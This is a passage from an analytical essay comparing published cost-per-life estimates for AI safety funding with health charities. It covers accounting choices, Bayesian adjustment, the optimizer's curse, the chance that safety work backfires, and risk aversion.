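A career estimate from 80,000 Hours has a similar problem. It thinks that 10,000 talented young people could achieve "something like a 1% reduction in the risks", and that each would save 1,000 present lives in expectation. In its dollar figures, 80,000 Hours counts a reduction of one percentage point as saving 100 million lives, so if the 1% is a percentage point, each person would save 10,000. If it means 1% of a 4% risk, each would save only 400. A relative reduction of 1% gives the published 1,000 only if the risk is 10%.

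### One belief, many prices

Suppose someone accepts the current guess by 80,000 Hours that $100 billion would remove one percentage point of risk. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic and that the field has already spent $3 billion. This person could report any of these costs:

| What the figure measures | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| Average over the $100 billion, everyone alive today | $1,200 |
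| Next $1 billion, everyone alive today | $150 |
| Last $1 billion, everyone alive today | $4,400 |
| Next $1 billion, counting 90 billion people as Hazem does | $14 |
| Last $1 billion, counting only Americans | $110,000 |

The highest cost is about 8,000 times the lowest, although all the figures rest on the same assumptions about AI, safety research and the probability of catastrophe. The figures differ because of accounting, and a reader can convert one into another if the author has said what it measures.

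Two figures in the 80,000 Hours article also differ mostly because one is an average and the other is marginal. 80,000 Hours estimates that the $100 billion would save lives at an average cost of $1,000 each, but wouldn't be surprised if the next $1 billion saved lives for less than $100 each. If returns are logarithmic, the $1,000 average implies about $150 per life for the next $1 billion, which is close to $100. The lower figure applies only to money for the most neglected problems, such as AI safety and biological risks.

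The size of the field matters for the same reason, but it is a fact about the world. If the field had spent only $30 million, as it probably had by early 2017, the next $1 billion in this example would save lives at about $28 each instead of $150.

Estimates can accidentally include people who are not yet born. 80,000 Hours multiplies by "about 10 billion people alive today", but the same article gives 10 billion as the population in the middle of the century. This makes its cost per life saved about 17% too low for people alive today. Wiblin wanted to include people born during the rest of his lifetime, but his figure of 8 billion is close to today's population, so counting only people alive today hardly changes his result.

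Hazem deliberately includes people not yet born, which lowers the cost per life by a factor of 11. Including a vast future population changes the result far more. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* illustrates reasoning its author once accepted by multiplying the median funding threshold by 1.4 × 10⁵² future lives, which gives about 3 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar. The same threshold gives about 0.002 lives saved per dollar when only people alive today are counted.

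Discounting matters less in estimates that leave out the distant future. A reader of Lewis's post quoted an analysis of biological risks in which raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% a year increased the cost per life-year by about 70%.

### Disagreements about the world

80,000 Hours converts Lewis's published mean to about $300,000 per life, 300 times its own $1,000. In this case the duration explains nothing, because both prices are for $100 billion of spending and a century's risk. With the 4% risk from the article's earlier version, the gap breaks down like this:

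| Difference | Factor |
|---|---|
| Risk of 4%, not 1% | 4 |
| Spending removes 25% of the risk, not 1% | 25 |
| 10 billion people, not 7.6 billion | 1.3 |
| Lewis averages costs instead of lives saved | 2.3 |
| All four multiplied together | About 300 |

The first two factors are disagreements about the world and produce a hundredfold difference, while the other two are differences in how the results are counted. 80,000 Hours calls Lewis too conservative about both the size of the risk and what the next billion dollars could do, which fairly describes where they disagree.

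Hazem and the 2023 career model differ mainly in the probability of catastrophe they assume. For a field of 2,000 people, the logarithmic model's cost per life is about a fiftieth of Hazem's. The logarithmic model removes 1.2 percentage points of risk per doubling, which is a relative cut of 6% if the risk is 20%, almost the same as Hazem's 5%. The difference between the starting probabilities, 20% and 0.75%, accounts for a factor of 27, and everything else accounts for less than a factor of two. Replacing Hazem's mistaken 0.75% with Samotsvety's actual 25% lowers his cost per life to between $62 and $124, which overlaps with the logarithmic model's $42 to $83.

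For spending, authors disagree much more about tractability, meaning how much risk a given effort removes. At the rates they assume, removing one percentage point would cost:

- $1.4 billion for Barry and Melchin
- $10 billion in the earlier version by 80,000 Hours, and $100 billion in the current one
- $2 trillion at Cotra's last-dollar rate
- $10 trillion for Lewis

Some of this range arises because authors disagree about how much risk there is to remove, and because Cotra's rate is for a grant made after the best opportunities are gone. The rest comes from different guesses. For example, 80,000 Hours raised its cost estimate tenfold without a new measurement. It explains in a footnote that it wanted relatively conservative, illustrative figures, which it thought made the point better than its earlier rough estimates.

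Lewis noted that anyone who thinks the risk or the tractability is ten times greater will get a correspondingly better result, and that such a disagreement is mostly empirical rather than about whether future people count. That is true of estimates that count the same people, but Hazem's headline result and Lewis's differ partly because they count different people.

### What an estimate has to state

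To compare one estimate with another, a reader needs to know:

- the event, its probability and the period that probability covers
- the share of living people the event would kill
- whether the risk reduction is relative or in percentage points, and how long it lasts
- the total cost, including how many years someone has to keep paying
- whether the effect is an average or that of the next dollar or researcher, and how large the field already is
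- which people the author counts, and at what date
- for inputs given as ranges, whether the author averaged the lives saved or the cost per life

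## Guessed inputs, harmful outcomes and the reliability of the result

An estimate can be clear about all of this and still depend on a guess, because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of AI safety work removes. If the guess implies that $100 saves a life, a donor has to decide how much to trust that figure. The best-known argument for discounting such figures heavily comes from GiveWell.

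### Adjusting an estimate towards experience

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky criticizes people who multiply rough guesses together and act on the answer. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you took the guess literally, you would let the child drown. Karnofsky objects that this ignores what you already know about how much good $1,000 usually does.

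Review sites face the same problem. A restaurant with three five-star reviews is probably no better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, handles this by adding ten average reviews of 3.66 stars each to every beer's total. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

For charities, the equivalent of the ten average reviews is a prior, meaning what you expected before you saw the estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the two combine like this:

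> adjusted estimate = (prior average ÷ prior spread² + estimate ÷ error²) ÷ (1 ÷ prior spread² + 1 ÷ error²)

The spread and the error are standard deviations. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky.

In an invented example, a donor has found that $100,000 given to a good program saves about 20 lives, or one for every $5,000, with a standard deviation of 20 lives. Someone then estimates that an AI safety project saves 1,000 lives per $100,000, or one for every $100.

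| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted lives saved per $100,000 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lives | 510 | $196 |
| 100 lives | 58 | $1,700 |
| 1,000 lives | 20.4 | $4,900 |

In the last row, the true figure could easily be zero or 2,000, so the estimate hardly changes the donor's mind. A claim ten times as large with ten times the error would change it even less. Karnofsky therefore distrusts people who cut a rough estimate by 90% "to be conservative". The right cut depends on how noisy the estimate is and how far it is from experience, and it can be much larger than 90%.

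The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that estimates need adjusting, but objected to the bell curves. Some health programs do harm, while others save so much money that their cost per life is close to zero. The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. The bell curve in the example makes a program that saves 1,000 lives practically impossible, so any noisy evidence for one has to be a mistake. If programs instead differ by multiples, with the same average of 20 lives and a standard deviation of a factor of ten for both the programs and the error, the $100 estimate becomes about $700 per life, still seven times better than the charity.

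David Barry, another reader, showed how much the result depends on the spread in cost-effectiveness among charities. He started from an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for $100, and assumed that this was among the best 5% of such charities. If the cost per life saved varies by a factor of ten across the middle 95% of charities, the typical charity saves a life for $260. If it varies by a factor of 10,000, the typical charity saves a life for $4,500. Nobody knows the right spread for AI safety projects, so Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to mark down a very favorable estimate, but it doesn't determine by how much.

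### The best-looking estimate

A donor who picks the program with the highest estimate will also tend to save fewer lives than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose ten programs each save 20 lives per $100,000, and that someone estimates each with a standard error of 10 lives. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 35 lives, and with 100 programs it will be about 45. In both cases, the highest estimate will nearly always be above the true figure of 20.

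This effect is called the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that it can also affect informal judgments, since people who compare options in their heads are relying on uncertain impressions. The curse matters most when some estimates are much noisier than others, because the option that looks best will tend to be one with a noisy estimate. A donor who compares malaria medicine, vaccines and a dozen AI safety projects, and funds whichever has the lowest estimated cost per life saved, will probably fund an AI safety project even if all of them are equally good.

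Even estimates based on careful data can be unreliable. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that the organization found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of estimates for foreign aid. In Karnofsky's experience, the longer GiveWell examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. There is little reason to expect less optimism in estimates for AI safety, which researchers can't check by running trials as they can for malaria medicine.

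### Whether the cautious estimates are lower bounds

One reply is that the exact figure doesn't matter if even a very pessimistic estimate is high enough. Hazem took this idea from a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, and tried to make every assumption modest to find the least that a safety career could be worth. Ord similarly defended a recommendation of a deworming charity by arguing that if 70% of a charity's money goes to a highly effective program, the charity is at least 70% as effective as that program, even if it wastes the rest.

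Ord's argument works because someone had studied deworming. For AI safety, there is no part of the work whose effect anyone has measured, so the lower bound has to be a guess as well. Several of the estimates in earlier sections came with a claim to be cautious:

| Estimate | Microdooms averted per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, "relatively conservative" | 100 |
| Cotra's last dollar, meant to be conservative | 5 |
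| Shulman and Thornley's package, "at least" | 2.5 |
| Jones's plausible minimum, first $1 billion | 0.12 |

The highest estimate is about 800 times the lowest, so most of the estimates can't be close to a true minimum. Spending on AI risk would have to avert about 24 microdooms per $1 billion to match the health charities, and only the 80,000 Hours estimate is above that.

Hazem's inputs aren't all cautious either. The 0.75% risk is twice the tournament superforecasters' median, and most of the 90 billion people at stake are not yet born. The 5% of risk removed per doubling is the low end of a range, but a reader of Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) guessed that range. Hazem acknowledges that the true figure would be near zero if today's research turns out to be useless against future systems.

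For someone who counts only people alive today, Hazem's inputs give 157 lives saved over a career, but three changes to those inputs are enough to overturn the conclusion. If the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%, each doubling removes 1% of it, and there is a 10% chance that nobody else would have done the work, the career saves about five lives. Donating roughly $7,000 a year to health charities for the same 3.6 years would save as many, and plenty of graduates could afford that.

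But a calculation that uses a pessimistic value for every input is too pessimistic overall. If each of those three values had a one-in-ten chance of being right, and the chances were independent, all three would be right only one time in a thousand. The reply is better if it uses probabilities. If there is a 10% chance that each doubling removes 5% of the risk, the expected benefit is at least a tenth of Hazem's estimate, even if research is useless otherwise. Karnofsky would object that the 10% is one more guess. The argument also assumes that safety work can't do harm.

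### When safety work does harm

In an April 2026 comment on Hazem's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, wrote that the hard part is making one's impact positive at all. He thinks that even worthless research does harm because it takes up other people's attention, and that researchers who exaggerate their results do more harm by encouraging people to believe the problem is closer to being solved than it is.

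Michael Dickens called the possibility of harm the biggest thing missing from Hazem's model. He believes that much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. He gave no example, but an obvious candidate is training language models on human ratings, which researchers developed partly for safety and which also made chatbots useful enough to become popular products. Dickens was less sure that work on current models does harm by crowding out research that would matter more for superintelligence.

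If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, bringing that catastrophe forward by one day loses about 2.3 million expected life-years. A project that averts 22 microdooms saves about 7.3 million, so speeding up AI by a little over three days would cancel the benefit. This calculation ignores the people AI might cure during those three days.

Hazem suggested accounting for harm by assuming a 90% chance that safety work reduces the risk and a 10% chance that it increases the risk by the same amount. That would lower the estimate by only a fifth. Dickens replied that adjusting the model matters less than having a theory of why past safety work did harm and a plan for avoiding such harm. This is good advice for someone choosing a career, but a donor still needs an estimate to compare causes.

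As one reviewer pointed out, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* compares emergency food only with AI safety, not with doing nothing. If both did harm, the less harmful one would look like a good investment.

### Rethink Priorities' model

The model that Rethink Priorities released in 2023 for comparing causes accounts for the chance that a project does harm. It simulates a project many times. In most simulations, a project to reduce existential risk changes nothing, but in some it prevents a catastrophe and in others it causes one.

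The default settings for a small AI safety project give it a 96.4% chance of having no effect. That sounds high, but a project achieves nothing if the problem is too hard for anyone to solve, or so easy that someone else would have solved it. If there is an effect, it has a 70% chance of being good. A bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. The expected result is

> chance of an effect × [(chance it is good × size of benefit) − (chance it is bad × size of harm)]

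Suppose a $500 million project would avert 1,000 microdooms if it went well, and that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. With a 3.6% chance of having any effect, the project gives these results:

| Chance that an effect is good | Harm compared with benefit | Expected microdooms averted | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 36 | $1,700 |
| 70% | 30% (default) | 22 | $2,700 |
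| 70% | Equal | 14.4 | $4,200 |
| 50% | 30% | 12.6 | $4,800 |
| 70% | Twice as large | 3.6 | $17,000 |
| 50% | Equal | 0 | No lives saved |
| 70% | Three times as large | −7.2 | About 60,000 lives lost |

Including harm at the default settings raises the cost per life saved by about 60%, a much smaller difference than most disagreements in this field. The result worsens quickly if the harm can exceed the benefit. If an effect has a 70% chance of being good, the project is expected to cause more deaths than it prevents once the harm is more than about 2.3 times the benefit.

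Whether harm is that large depends on the project. A small study of a model's internal workings seems unlikely to do much damage. A failed campaign for a law, or a technique that makes a dangerous model look safe enough to release, could do more. One group's mistake can also hurt other groups trying to influence the same government. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* considers this problem most relevant to AI grants.

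The defaults are guesses as well. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' announcement, one reader noticed that the model gave a huge AI safety project a higher chance of having no effect than a small one. A developer agreed with the reader's reasoning and wrote that all the default assumptions "should be taken lightly". The results are also unstable when the model includes a long future. The estimated average can be positive in one run of 150,000 simulations and negative in the next, and it takes billions of simulations to settle.

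Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes results for a shorter period, the next 120 to 180 years. Surveys of researchers typically suggest that an effective project averts between 10 and 1,000 microdooms per $1 billion. One scenario gives a project a 20% chance of having any effect, and a 55% chance that the effect is good. Multiplying the survey range by both chances gives 1.1 to 110 microdooms per $1 billion, before subtracting any harm. The health charities' figure of 24 is well within that range. Clatterbuck concludes that a project with a very large potential benefit can still be worthwhile despite a fair chance of backfiring, but that this chance is extremely important when the benefit is more realistic.

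### Donors who dislike gambling

Some donors care about more than the average outcome. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities used her own intuition and a Twitter poll to decide what counts as "moderate" risk aversion. The poll was about whether to save ten people for certain or take a chance of saving 1,000. Someone who cares only about the expected number of people saved would gamble at any chance above 1%. About a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance of more than 5%.

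One simple way to apply that answer to other gambles is to raise the probability of each good outcome to the power of 1.54, which turns 5% into 1%. In the default version of the $500 million project, the 2.5% chance of averting 1,000 microdooms then counts as 0.35%. The 1.1% chance of harm counts as 1.7%, because the rule lowers the chance of avoiding harm. The project's value falls from 22 microdooms to −1.5, so this donor would rather do nothing.

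Donors probably should not think this way. People whose lives are at risk have no reason to care whether any particular donation made the difference, and the combined result of many small gambles by different donors is more predictable. A different kind of risk aversion, an especially strong wish to avoid a future in which billions die, gives donors more reason to fund prevention, as long as it is unlikely to backfire. Clatterbuck reports that risk-averse methods sometimes favor reducing existential risk more strongly than a simple average does, and sometimes favor global health.

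Rethink Priorities has since built a newer model, which it uses to divide donations between causes. Some versions resemble Karnofsky's adjustment. They give progressively less weight to simulated results above the 97.5th percentile, so that a few very large successes can't determine the average. Rethink Priorities admits that this threshold is a judgment call, and that its assumption about how much extinction risk a given project can remove is still uncertain.

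### Speculative forecasts against proven charities

Clark (2025) argues that uncertain forecasts about AI should not divert money that could save children from malaria for about $4,500 each. Clark uses published figures to estimate that AI safety saves a life for $3,550, although the scores in the calculation give about $2,800. Clark also argues that AI companies have nearly run out of human writing to train on, and that training on AI-generated text will slow progress outside areas such as mathematics and coding. Adjusting three inputs by about a factor of three each raises the cost per life to $89,100.

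The forecast of slow progress looks much weaker now that Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's AI researchers in 2027. But Clark's starting figure is too favorable for anyone who counts only people alive today, because Clark assumes that extinction would mean the loss of a trillion lives. Clark also multiplies Shulman and Thornley's reduction of 0.1 percentage points by the probability of catastrophe, which that reduction already includes. With both problems corrected, the starting cost is about $48,000 per life. That is ten times what a health charity pays to save a life, before accounting for any doubts about AI progress, although most of the spending behind the figure is on pandemics.

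Clark also estimates the cost of saving a life if AGI is less than 20 years away. The estimate assumes that $1 billion has a 3% chance of getting Western countries to adopt rules that give ten more years of life to 1% of the people a catastrophe would kill. The cost per life is about $33,000 if the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity and about $6,700 if it would kill half. These inputs are guesses too, so Clark's case for proven charities has the same weakness as the estimates Clark criticizes.

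Donors who refuse to make any such guess still have to choose where to give. If they choose malaria medicine because it saves more living people, they are implicitly judging that $1 billion of AI safety work averts fewer than 24 microdooms. Rethink Priorities argues that there is little reason to think people's mental models are any better than explicit ones, and that writing the assumptions down at least lets others challenge them.

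Karnofsky would rather state an intuition openly than use a formula that omits most of what he knows. Amodei similarly argued in the comments on the 2011 post that maximizing expected value may be the right goal, but explicit calculations are often misleading in practice because they are too hard to do well. Karnofsky also worries that if donors always chose the highest estimate, charities would have an incentive to work on whatever sounded most valuable and to publish nothing that might lower their estimates.

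The history of Hazem's calculator supports Rethink Priorities on one point. A reader could spot the mistaken 0.75% because Hazem had written it down with a source, and nobody could have corrected an intuition in the same way. But the 33-fold error is a good reason not to have acted on the original figure. Explicit estimates seem more useful for finding which input people disagree about than for ranking AI safety against malaria medicine.

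### Evidence that could narrow the guess

Several independent estimates would help. Karnofsky gives more weight to a conclusion when unrelated lines of analysis support it, because their errors partly cancel out. In the example with the $100 estimate, averaging 100 independent estimates would reduce the error from 1,000 lives to 100, and the adjusted cost from $4,900 to $1,700. Published estimates for AI safety are far from independent, since several authors relied on guesses by 80,000 Hours.

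Researchers could also split the effect of a grant into steps and measure some of them. The money has to produce useful research, AI companies have to adopt it, the research has to make their systems behave better, and better behavior has to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose each step is uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction (one standard deviation). If the errors are independent, the top of the 90% range for the whole chain is about 2,000 times the bottom. Measuring two steps exactly would reduce that ratio to about 200.

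The first step is the easiest to study. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among the borderline ones by lottery and compare their careers a few years later. This would show how much the program adds and how easily one researcher replaces another. Counting publications is a poor substitute. Arb Research says its 2025 survey of the field's teams and papers mostly captured work that is easy to turn into a paper. A project can also produce many papers without making anyone safer.

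For the second and third steps, researchers could check which techniques AI companies use and compare models trained with and without them. The comparison would have to include unfamiliar situations and later models, since a technique that works only on the test it was designed for may not help against a more capable system. Researchers could also test Dickens's claim by checking whether the technique made the product more useful, and how much sooner the company released it as a result.

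The last step is the hardest because nobody can observe how many catastrophes a technique prevents. Forecasters could estimate the risk by 2050 twice, once with current safety spending and once with an extra $10 billion. Their answers would still be judgments, but they would directly address the quantity used in the formula and come from people who had not chosen it to support a conclusion. Even then, the extra spending would match the health charities if it reduced the risk by only 0.024 percentage points. That is less than the superforecasters' entire estimate of 0.03% for extinction by 2050, but far too small to detect in answers that people round to the nearest percent.
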